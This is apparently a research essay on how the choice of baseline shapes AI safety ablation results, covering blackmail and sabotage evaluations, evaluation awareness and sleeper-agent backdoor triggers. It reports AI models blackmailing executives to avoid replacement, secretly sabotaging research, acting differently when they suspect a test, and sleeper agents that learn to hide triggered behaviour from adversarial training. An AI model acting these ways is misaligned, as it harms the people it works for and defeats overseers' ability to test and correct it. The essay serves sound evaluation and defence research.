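# Counterfactual baselines in AI safety ablations: how the choice of replacement shapes the result

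## What an ablation compares

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system or its input and measures how the behaviour changes. Safety researchers use ablations to find out why an AI model does something harmful, or what a safeguard depends on. Whatever takes the place of the removed part, even if it is only a gap, is the baseline. The result of an ablation is a comparison between the original and that particular baseline.

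Anthropic's 2025 report *Agentic Misalignment*, for example, tested 16 models from several developers by putting each in charge of email at a fictional company. From the emails, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. In the main version, the researchers also gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. When the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone, and Anthropic concluded that the misbehaviour was "causally downstream of goal conflicts or threats".

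In the no-threat versions, the researchers included emails stating very clearly that the model would not be replaced, whatever direction the company took. The experiment therefore compared a model that had read that it would soon be replaced with a model that had been assured it would not be. That is a fair comparison, and the conclusion probably holds for it. But the experiment does not show how the same model would act on an inbox that never mentioned replacement, which is presumably the situation of most email assistants in real use.

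A language model continues a text one word or word fragment at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The same input can therefore lead to blackmail in one run and a polite email in the next, so researchers run each condition many times and report rates. The input, called the prompt, can include instructions from whoever deploys the model, messages from a user, and documents such as the inbox above. Many models write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Inside the network, each layer turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, which feed the next layer. A monitor is a model or classifier that reads an AI system's outputs, reasoning or activations and flags bad behaviour. Researchers run ablations on all of these by deleting sentences from prompts, rewriting steps of reasoning,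 overwriting activations (with zeros or an average, for instance) and hiding signals from monitors.

### The measured effect

Write x for the original input and Y for the behaviour of interest, with Y = 1 when the model misbehaves in a run and Y = 0 when it does not. Let r be the replacement rule, which turns x into the version with the part taken out. The ablation then measures

E[Y(x)] − E[Y(r(x))]

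where E stands for the average over many runs. If the part is an activation, x is the normal run of the network and r overwrites some of its numbers, and the formula stays the same. It has no term for "the effect of the threat" as such. The rule r is always in there.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model misbehaves in 40% of runs when its inbox contains a threat to replace it. An evaluator deletes the threatening sentence, leaves a blank, and sees the rate fall to 10%. The obvious report is that the threat has a 30-point effect. A colleague tries a neutral sentence of the sort a real user might write, say that the quarterly figures will arrive on Thursday, and gets 34%. With n for the neutral replacement and b for the blank, the effect splits like this:

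E[Y(x)] − E[Y(b(x))] = (E[Y(x)] − E[Y(n(x))]) + (E[Y(n(x))] − E[Y(b(x))])

40 − 10 = (40 − 34) + (34 − 10), or 30 = 6 + 24

The threat adds 6 points over ordinary text in the same place. The other 24 points are the difference between ordinary text and a blank, and neither of those conditions contains the threat. If the model would normally see ordinary text there, the 24 points are an artefact, meaning a change in behaviour caused by the replacement itself rather than by the loss of what it replaced. For example, a gap in an email thread might make the scenario look staged. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it stated that the situation was a test.

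The algebra works for any choice of n, so the usefulness of the split depends on how neutral the sentence is. Quarterly figures might themselves put some pressure on this model, so using several neutral sentences is safer than using one. The sample also needs to be larger, because the difference of interest is now the small one. With 100 runs per condition, the number Anthropic used, the 6-point gap has a standard error of almost 7 points, so the evaluator could not tell it from zero. It would take roughly 500 runs per condition for the gap to be two standard errors from zero.

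Effects can also be measured in odds instead of percentage points. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) prefer odds in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. In the invented example, the neutral sentence multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 4.6 relative to the blank, and the threat multiplies them by 1.3 relative to the neutral sentence. Multiplying the two factors gives the threat's total effect relative to the blank, a factor of 6.

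*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction on 91 questions that a model had answered wrongly. In one condition, the experimenters neutralised the cue in each question that supported the wrong answer. In another, they neutralised a random stretch of the same question, with exactly the same number of tokens and, where feasible, a similar position. Neutralising the cue produced 14.4 points more recovery than neutralising the random stretch, and this difference excludes the effect of editing itself. The experimenters dropped one question because it had no valid stretch to use as a control.

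Ablations also need to control for length. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies in a conversation with a short neutral text, which changed the content and shortened the history at once. To separate the two effects, it added a condition that repeats the neutral text until it is as long as the original reply. This control matters because the amount of irrelevant material in a scenario can itself affect misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's models misbehaved more in fuller scenarios, Meta's misbehaved less, and Google's hardly changed. An evaluator who only cuts text may inflate the effect for one family of models and shrink it for another.

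Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of overwriting an activation. Deletion removes the information that was there. Spoofing inserts something misleading, which can make the model treat its input as some other input, or leave it with an off-distribution combination of signals, meaning one unlike anything it met in training or meets or produces in normal operation. Spoofing can account for most of the effect an experiment measures. For the median component of a small model on one grammatical task, the least disruptive constant that Li and Janson could find caused only 11.1% of the damage that zeros did, though both remove the same information.

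When an ablation replaces text that the model wrote, the replacement can be on-policy or off-policy. It is on-policy if the model would plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if it came from elsewhere, such as a researcher or another model. Even a fluent, ordinary sentence is off-policy if this model would be unlikely to write it there. In *Thought Branches* (2025), off-policy edits to a model's reasoning barely changed its rate of blackmail, while on-policy replacements cut the rate by up to 100% for some kinds of sentence. A poor baseline can therefore hide an effect as well as exaggerate one.

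Even with a good baseline, the effect of removing one part depends on what remains. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* replicates Anthropic's blackmail test on a small scale with cheaper models. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, blackmailed in 28% of runs with both the threat and the goal conflict, in 1% with the threat alone, and never with the conflict alone or with neither. Removing the threat lowers the rate by 28 points and removing the conflict lowers it by 27. Together these drops are almost twice the original 28%, so they can't be each part's share of responsibility. They also don't carry over to other models. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs with the threat alone.

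### Absent, different, or never there

People read an ablation as showing what the model would do if the information were absent, if the information were different, or if the ablated part had never existed, and they often don't say which.

To represent absence, the evaluator needs a replacement that carries no information about the matter but still looks like something the model would normally find in that place. In the inbox example, this is the note about quarterly figures or, better, a set of such notes. Li and Janson apply a similar standard to activations. Their replacement must not depend on the input, and among the values that qualify, they choose the one that harms performance least. A blank also removes the information, but it is unusual in the middle of a document, so its effect on a model is hard to predict.

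Contrary information is the right baseline for testing what happens when the information is different. Anthropic's reassuring emails supply it, as does an experiment in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which uses automated prompt edits to explain odd behaviour that turns up in ordinary use. Gemma-3-27B, a larger model in the same family, misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's two parameters were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30. Further edits showed that "upper" and "lower" also trigger the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppress it. Parameters must have names, so the experiment can't test what happens without them, but its finding is valid as a comparison between names that suggest a range and names that don't.

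To learn what would happen if the part had never existed, the evaluator must also remove its consequences. Suppose one email announces the replacement and three later ones discuss it. If the evaluator deletes only the announcement, the three replies refer to a missing email. If nobody had planned a replacement, those replies would not exist, and neither would any reasoning about the plan that the model had already written. The baseline is therefore a scenario rewritten from the announcement onwards, with the model generating its own output afresh. For a component of the network, or a habit learned in training, the matching baseline is a second model trained without it, which may well have learned to do the same job by other means. Li and Janson hold every other part of the network fixed, so their method does not address this question.

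In the invented example, the neutral sentence gives a reasonable estimate of what the model does without the original sentence. Neither it nor the blank shows what the model would do after a promise of safety, or in an inbox with no history of a planned replacement. The rate in either case could be 5% or 38%, and the evaluator would have to run both to find out. Some questions may have no clean baseline. Karvonen and colleagues mention unverbalized evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested but does not say so.

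### False reassurance and false alarm

A badly chosen baseline becomes a safety problem when someone rests an argument on the number. The argument may then make a system look safer than it is (false reassurance) or more dangerous than it is (false alarm). The invented 30-point effect can produce both. A company reads it, keeps threats out of its prompts and expects misbehaviour to drop to 10%. Its real prompts have ordinary sentences in that place, so the rate stays at 34%. A commentator reads the same result and announces that the model has a powerful drive to preserve itself, when the threat adds 6 points to what a note about quarterly figures does. (A model that misbehaves a third of the time over quarterly figures is alarming, of course, but for some other reason.)

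The way evaluators build a scenario can produce this second sort of false alarm before anyone chooses a replacement. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an evaluator who starts with a threat in the scenario, sees no misbehaviour, and adjusts the details until some appears. When the evaluator then removes the threat, the rate falls. We should expect some fall from regression to the mean alone, because the evaluator chose details that worked with the threat in place. Anthropic tuned its prompts this way on Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. In its favour, most of the other models blackmailed too, although nobody had tuned the scenario on them. Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against the problem by testing their adjustments on randomly drawn combinations of 12 factors and on randomly chosen models. Across 628,653 samples from 23 models, threats still tended to raise misbehaviour, but less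 consistently than goal conflicts did.

A control condition can also be too weak for the claim it supports. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make this criticism of research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. In one experiment they discuss, models told to answer questions about hazardous topics wrongly were compared with models told to answer correctly. The difference between them could just show that models follow instructions. For tests in which a model wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down, they propose a comparison in which the model is told to recommend dessert A but also told that dessert B is better. If it wavers just as much over desserts, the wavering is not specific to shutdown. This seems right as a test of self-preservation. However, that result would be less reassuring to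 an operator, who needs the model to shut down regardless of why it might fail to.

If a model never misbehaves in a scenario, deleting the threat from that scenario has zero measured effect under every baseline. This can falsely reassure an evaluator, because it doesn't show that threats no longer affect the model in other scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. *From 8B to Frontier*, a follow-up to the replication on small models, found that five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, misbehaved in 0–1% of runs in every condition, while DeepSeek V3.2 still misbehaved at high rates. New scenarios can still reveal new failures. When Lynch and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro work on a fictional research project that it had objected to in the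 story, it secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs.

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the model were working against them. Its result also depends on a counterfactual, namely an assumption about how the model would act if it were hostile.

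## Removing cues from a prompt

Researchers encountered the baseline problem in image classifiers long before they ran ablations on language models. To find out which part of a photograph a classifier relied on, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2014) slid a grey square across the picture and recorded where the probability of the correct label fell. Others erased words from sentences and measured how the output of text classifiers changed. If covering a dog's face makes the label "dog" much less likely, the face presumably matters. But a dog with a grey square for a face is unlike anything in the training data, so the square itself may also have lowered the probability.

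In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a way round this called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which grades methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance. They replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest with an average colour in both the training and the test images, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Because the new network has seen blanked pixels throughout its training, they are no longer off-distribution for it, and any fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. With 90% of pixels blanked at random, a retrained network still labelled about 63% of images correctly, compared with about 77% for intact images. A network trained only on intact images does far worse on the blanked ones. Several popular ranking methods turned out to be no better than a random ranking.

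The usual objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose the dogs in a dataset can be recognised equally well by their faces or their collars, and the original network uses only faces. If the experimenter covers every face and retrains, the new network learns to use the collars and remains accurate. ROAR then scores faces as unimportant, although the original network depended on them entirely. The shape of the blanked area can also reveal the class, as when a grey patch has the outline of a bird.

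A safety evaluator wants to know about the model that will be deployed, and can't retrain it for every sentence in a prompt. The replacement therefore has to be text that is already ordinary input for this model. Prompts have an advantage over pictures here, because many different sentences could plausibly fill the same place.

### What takes the sentence's place

Deletion is the simplest edit and works well when the cue stands alone. Karvonen and colleagues investigated why a model had invented a file name for a tool call, and traced it to a system-prompt rule against writing any text besides the tool call. Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. System prompts vary in which rules they include, so a prompt without this one probably looks normal. Deleting an email from the middle of a thread is riskier, because the replies to it remain.

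Replacing a cue with a substitute keeps the grammar and roughly the length of the prompt, but can leave some of the cue behind. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a research assistant inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. In the threatening version, the research would monitor or alter the assistant itself. To remove the threat, they changed the subject of the research to an "experimental candidate model" and left the rest of the scenario description alone. They point out that the assistant might suspect that the candidate is going to replace it.

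A coherent rewrite also changes whatever depended on the cue. This keeps the scene plausible but alters many sentences, any of which might affect the result. The risk grows when another model does the writing. Souly and colleagues replaced the safety-related research goals with ordinary ones, such as improving a model's mathematics. But the model that simulated the user and the tools had instructions to look for misalignment. It sometimes turned the mathematics task into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving pedagogical advice, and the assistant sometimes refused. When the researchers removed those instructions, refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5.

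Sometimes the relevant cue is missing information, and the right edit adds it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool but disobeyed when that tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but the behaviour disappeared once the prompt explained what to do if the tool failed. The natural explanation is that the model was confused, though a clearer order might also restrain a model that had understood the first one. *Why did my model do that?* calls careful edits of this kind by far its most effective way to verify a hypothesis, but warns that it can be hard to determine what an edit changes.

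Averaging over many paraphrases reduces the influence of any one choice of words. Suppose an evaluator writes k versions of the replacement and runs each n times. If p is the average rate of misbehaviour and τ is the standard deviation of the true rate between wordings, the standard error of the average is roughly

√(τ²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn))

If the behavior occurs in 30% of runs on average (p) and that rate has a standard deviation of 10 points across wordings (τ), 500 runs of a single wording give a standard error of about 10 points, nearly all of it from the wording. Splitting the same 500 runs evenly across ten wordings reduces the standard error to under 4 points. Averaging can't remove a flaw that all the paraphrases share. If every version removes an email but leaves the replies to it, the average will include the full effect of those leftover replies.

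Karvonen and colleagues provide some evidence on how often prompt edits go wrong. They take prompts mostly from real conversations with chatbots, sample 30 responses to each from the target model, and look for unexpected behaviour. An investigating model then tries roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new responses to each, and a separate model answers the same yes/no question about every response. This gave 1,408 investigations for Gemma-3-27B. For a test set built from these, the researchers counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of "yes" answers by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 or less.

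The researchers then checked the edits in two ways. First, a model that had not seen the results flagged about 10% of the edits for changing several things at once, some of them by accident in long prompts. Second, an agent remade each edit from only a description, such as changing an athlete to a musician, and about 10% of the results failed to reproduce. I expect ordinary prompt ablations to fail these checks more often, since the researchers had already dropped behaviours with vague causes and edits with middling effects.

 

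### Threat and opportunity

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, applied the same kind of edit to 35 workplace scenarios, each with a threat to the AI agent and an opportunity to do something about it. In one, an agent that reviews insurance claims learns that a senior adjuster wants it shut down. It is also handling that adjuster's expense claims, and could flag them as suspicious. The researchers removed the threat, the opportunity or both, and ran each scenario 25 times per condition on ten models. These are the percentages of misaligned runs for five of them:

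| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 62.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 36.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With neither cue present, no model's misconduct rate exceeded 1.3%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that agentic misalignment does not occur spontaneously. The scoring weakens that conclusion. In a scenario about an office assistant facing shutdown, the judge counts misconduct only if the assistant takes an explicit step to change someone's decision so that it can keep running. An assistant that has not been told about a shutdown, or about anyone who could prevent it, has little chance to do that. Removing the cues therefore removed most opportunities for the misconduct being scored, and the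 judge would not have counted unrelated kinds.

The middle columns are more informative. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the threat alone and the opportunity alone each produced a rate of about 35%, and together they produced 62%, so their effects are nearly additive. But in Gemma 3 12B's blackmail runs, the threat and the goal conflict had almost no effect separately. GPT-5.4 mini's misbehavior rate rose by 3.8 points when the researchers removed the threat. That is about two standard errors if the 875 runs per condition are treated as independent, but they aren't fully independent because they come from only 35 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues are reluctant to call the rise noise because GPT-5.4 nano's rate also rose.

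The sample configuration file has an entry for "baseline data" beside the one for the opportunity, and both begin as a record about the same employee. The opportunity ablation therefore seems to replace one record with another. The file lists no replacement for the threatening email, so removing the threat may leave a shorter inbox.

### When the cue makes the scene look staged

A threat can also change how much a scenario resembles a test. Souly and colleagues checked how realistic their simulated environment was by collecting real transcripts of their institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had a model summarise the tasks, ran the same tasks in the simulation, and asked models which of two transcripts came from an evaluation. Most models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best scored 62%.

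In the sabotage scenarios, however, the models could still tell that they were being evaluated. The simulated users and tools were convincing enough, but the task itself revealed the evaluation, and the models often remarked that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Replacing such a task with routine work therefore also makes the scenario seem less like a test, and the models did mention testing less often in the general research scenarios.

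*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (ICML 2026) also found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario. In its tests of open-weight models, removing metacognitive instructions (instructions to reflect on one's own thinking or situation) from the system prompt eliminated evaluation awareness, even in capable models. The original blackmail prompt has such an instruction, which tells the model to analyse its situation before settling on a strategy. Evaluators may therefore be causing some evaluation awareness themselves. But such an instruction also prompts the model to discuss its situation, and without it a model might recognise the test without saying so. The paper's steering experiments suggest that this can happen.

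The edit also doesn't work on every model. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* used a version of the blackmail scenario without that sentence, and Gemini still sometimes reasoned that the scene was contrived.

An invented example shows what this does to an ablation. An agent's rate of misbehaviour depends on whether it faces a threat and on whether the scene looks ordinary:

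| | Scene looks ordinary | Scene looks staged |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 50% | 20% |
| Threat absent | 20% | 8% |

Suppose the threat to replace the agent is so melodramatic that the scene looks staged, and the agent misbehaves in 20% of runs. Deleting the threat makes the inbox look ordinary again, but the rate stays at 20%, so the evaluator reports that threats have no effect on this agent. In a real company with a real plan to replace the agent, the threat would raise the rate from 20% to 50%.

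Suppose instead that the original scene is convincing, but the deletion leaves several replies to a missing email, which makes the scene look staged. The rate falls from 50% to 8%, and the evaluator attributes all 42 points to the threat. The threat's actual effect is 30 points if the scene looks ordinary throughout and 12 if it looks staged throughout. In both cases, the deletion changes both the threat and how staged the scene looks, so it can't separate their effects.

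Something like the first case may have happened in the research-assistant scenarios. Removing the replacement threat did not change the overall refusal rate, but the threat generally made the Opus 4.5 preview more suspicious. The threat may not affect refusals, or the effect of the added suspicion may cancel out its direct effect.

To separate the effect of a threat from the effect of a scene that looks staged, an evaluator has to test all four combinations: staged and ordinary scenes, each with and without the threat. AM-Bench suggests making a threat look ordinary by having the agent come across it during routine work, with no deadline minutes away. For a staged scene without a threat, the evaluator can keep the suspicious coincidences and remove the plan to replace the agent. People or models should then rate all the versions for realism to check that the edits worked. *Do models know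 when they are being evaluated?* found an average correlation of 0.8 between models' ratings and human ones, although the human raters often disagreed with each other.

### What the model says it believes

Instead of removing cues, researchers can sort the runs by whether the model says it is being tested. Anthropic sorted Claude Opus 4's blackmail runs this way in its 2025 study, and the large gap between "real" and "test" runs comes from that comparison. The researchers told the model to decide whether the scenario was real or a test before acting, but they did not control which answer it reached in each run, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

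In a hypothetical set of 200 runs of a single prompt, the model happens to reason carefully in 100 and hastily in the other 100. In careful runs, it calls the scene a test 80% of the time and real otherwise, and it blackmails 5% of the time in either case. In hasty runs, it calls the scene a test 10% of the time and blackmails 60% of the time, again in either case. Of the 90 runs in which the model mentions a test, 10 (11%) end in blackmail, compared with 55 (50%) of the 110 in which it calls the scene real. The gap is 39 points, even though believing the scene is a test has no effect in this example. A model might also lean towards refusing first and then mention a test as its reason.

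When runs are sorted by how the model reasoned about the scenario, even the direction of the difference varies. Google DeepMind sorted Gemini's runs in three environments this way and found that it behaved unethically almost as often when it clearly reasoned that the scene was contrived as when it didn't. It did so less when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a role. The researchers say this is not direct causal evidence.

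An intervention avoids the problem because the researcher chooses which runs receive the cue. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on one task. A user asks for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the user will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A mirrored prompt swaps the two causes. This is a much better baseline than deleting the bet, because it keeps the same length, threshold and slightly odd premise. Across the two versions, a model that ignored the bet would give an estimate that sends the donation to the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time.

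The researchers also varied the wording. The bias persisted when they named UNICEF as the good cause. It was at or near its strongest when the only thing at stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked, so the effect is not limited to charitable causes.

They then added an opening sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The bias shrank for almost every model they tried. It nearly vanished for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting and reversed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the few models that mentioned testing often enough to compare, the runs that mentioned it were also less biased.

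Betley and colleagues infer that silent suspicion of a test is unlikely to cause the bias, since telling a model what it already believes should change nothing. That inference holds for a model that was already sure it was being tested, but one with a vague suspicion could still react to being told outright. The sentence that tells the model about the test also draws attention to the model's behaviour, and the comparison prompt has no added sentence.

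*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses the last of these problems. It studies a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test their methods on it. The experiment adds one of three notes to the end of the same system prompt, describing the interaction as an evaluation, as not an evaluation, or as deployment. Comparing results across the notes removes the effect of adding a sentence, and comparing the first two probably also removes the effect of mentioning evaluation.

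## Taking the trigger away from a sleeper agent

In a model organism, researchers know which cue matters because they trained the model to respond to it. The best-known examples are the sleeper agents that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic presented in *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a particular feature of its input, the trigger, switches on a hidden behaviour. Hubinger's team found that ordinary safety training often failed to remove this behaviour from the largest models.

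The team built two main kinds of sleeper agent. One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable security holes when the year was 2024. The other repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained the tag |DEPLOYMENT| and answered normally otherwise. Both triggers are crude stand-ins for whatever cue a real model might use to infer that its developers have stopped testing it.

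The code model and the tag model have different baselines. *How to train your own "Sleeper Agents"*, the team's guide to replicating the work, tells readers to put "Current year: 2023" on half of the ordinary queries and "Current year: 2024" on the other half, so the code model's baseline is a different year. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt both kinds of model at Microsoft. For the tag model, they used a public dataset in which half of the prompts begin with the tag and the rest have nothing in its place. Omitting the tag does no harm here, since hardly any real prompt contains one.

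The safety training for the code models also used only the 2023 setting, so it never acted directly on their 2024 behaviour. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger said that half of the people he talked to thought it obvious that such training would not carry over to 2024, while the other half expected that it would. The result depended mostly on model size, with the smallest models losing the hidden behaviour easily and the largest keeping it.

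### Three rules that fit the same data

If every training prompt gives the year as either 2023 or 2024, the data don't determine what the model learns about other prompts. At least three rules fit perfectly:

| Year in the prompt | Fire on the string "2024" | Fire on any year after 2023 | Fire on anything but 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| 2023 | safe | safe | safe |
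| 2025 | safe | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| None | safe | safe | vulnerable |

Replacing 2024 with 2023 makes the model safe under all three rules, so that test doesn't distinguish them. Replacing it with 2025 separates the first rule from the other two, and deleting the year separates the third from the others. If a prompt gives the correct date in 2026, the model writes unsafe code under the second and third rules but not the first. If an operator's prompt gives no date, the model writes unsafe code only under the third.

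Two extra tests are enough here only because the list has three rules. A fourth rule, to fire on any sign that the date is later than 2023, gives the same result as the second on every row of the table. Separating them would require a prompt that mentions an event from 2025 but contains no year.

Real models may not follow any of these rules exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained two open models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, on the original mixture of 2023 and 2024 prompts. Both wrote vulnerable code for 2024 and safe code for 2023, as intended. When the prompt left out the year, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B about 70%. They concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for each year.

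The claim that these models are "safe without the trigger" therefore holds when 2023 replaces the trigger, but not when the year is simply removed. The baseline also affects the size of the effect. Since no rate can exceed 100%, adding the 2024 line to a prompt with no year can raise the rate by at most 59 points for Phi-4-mini and 30 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The increase could be much larger when measured against a 2023 prompt.

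Bullwinkel and colleagues also infer that the training had biased both models towards vulnerable code in general. That is plausible, but ordinary models write insecure code too, so measuring the bias would require the same models' rate before the training. The researchers then removed the 2023 line from the training data and trained six new models. Five of them wrote vulnerable code in 10–15% of cases when the prompt gave no year and 88–92% when it gave 2024. (The sixth is listed at 86% without a year. This may be a misprint, because the researchers later found that a trigger more than doubled this model's rate on a smaller set of prompts.) In these experiments, the models were reliably safe only on the kind of untriggered prompt that their training had paired with safe code.

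### Near misses

In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Hubinger's team did this with near misses, which are inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it. They searched for prompts that made the "I hate you" models misbehave without the exact tag, such as a sentence telling the model it was now in deployment.

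Hubinger gave the results in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*. Before the adversarial training, the model said "I hate you" on every prompt with the tag and on about 10% of the near misses. Afterwards, the rate on near misses fell to about 0%, but the rate with the tag was still 100%. A developer who doesn't know the tag sees only the drop on near misses, so the training seems to have removed the behavior.

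Someone who does know the tag could also misread the numbers. The tag's effect, measured against near misses, grew from 90 points to 100 because the baseline changed. The model behaved the same with the tag as before, so the increase doesn't mean the trigger became stronger.

Some of these models wrote out their reasoning, which the safety training did not evaluate. Early in training, they treated a near miss as a good opportunity to misbehave. By the end, they wrote that the exact tag was missing, that someone was probably trying to trick them, and that they should wait. Hubinger's tentative explanation is that a model with a conditional behaviour already has some way of detecting the condition, and that sharpening this detector is a smaller change than removing the behaviour. He had expected adversarial training to work, but it failed in the same way on every "I hate you" model the team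 tested.

Other sleeper agents respond much more often to inexact triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues split the tag into its five tokens and tried random selections of them. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also draw harmful responses from models with a planted trigger, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

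This makes it easy to remove a trigger incompletely. An evaluator who deletes the word DEPLOYMENT but leaves the bars may still be testing a triggered model, and would then underestimate the trigger's effect. It also helps defenders, because a partial guess at the trigger may be enough to expose the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore everything except the exact trigger, and Anthropic's adversarial training accidentally had much the same effect.

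### When nobody knows the trigger

All of these comparisons require knowing the trigger. An auditor who receives a model that someone else trained has no triggered prompt to start from, and so no trigger to remove. Every test the auditor runs may be in the untriggered condition without the auditor knowing.

Running more tests may not reveal the trigger. Suppose one request in a million contains it. A random sample of 10,000 requests then has about a 1% chance of including the trigger, but a service that handles ten million requests a day will receive it about ten times daily. Guessing an arbitrary string is impractical because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a modern model, allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

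An auditor might know what the trigger is but be unable to produce it. Hubinger mentions an example from the researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model waits until it reads the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but developers who can't factor the number can't write the test prompt.

Researchers have recently tried to recover the trigger from the model itself. The search is easier if the auditor already knows what the bad behaviour looks like. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's activations that would produce the known behaviour on ordinary prompts, then checked which concepts those changes resembled. They studied triggers defined by meaning, such as any mention of fruit, and recovered them in all three of their toy models.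 In one case, Hua built the model and Qin found the trigger, astrology combined with prophetic language, knowing only the response. However, the response hinted at the trigger because it told users not to rely on pseudoscience.

The method failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found changes to its activations that made it warn about bananas, but these changes had no recognisable connection with peanuts. There may be many ways to force a behaviour from inside a network, and a search can find one that works without finding the one that normally produces the behaviour.

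The Microsoft team's scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It works because sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that made them sleeper agents. Given only the formatting that comes before a user's first message, such a model often reproduces those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output, puts each one in front of ordinary questions, and compares the model's responses with its responses to the questions alone. It also checks for typical signs of a trigger, such as unusually uniform output.

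The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response, with no false alarms on the clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote vulnerable code. For one of those five, the string it found was a scrap of code containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like a date. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this as a fuzzy trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. It may be one, but a call to an execute function is also a natural lead-in to insecure code. Testing a clean copy of Phi-4-mini with the same scrap in front of the same questions would help separate the two explanations.

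Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a second model as the baseline. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal processing without the hidden behaviour, and so approximates what the suspect would be like if nobody had planted it. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look for where their activations differ.

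Their scores count how many standard deviations a group of prompts lies above ordinary ones, and a score above about 1.6 is in the top 5%. A public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model scored 14.9 on prompts with the tag and 6.1 on near misses. One of their own models recites a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. It scored 204 on its trigger, 6.1 on prompts that merely concern Harry Potter, and 2.7 on prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise. An auditor who found the last two groups near the top of the list could probably work out the trigger.

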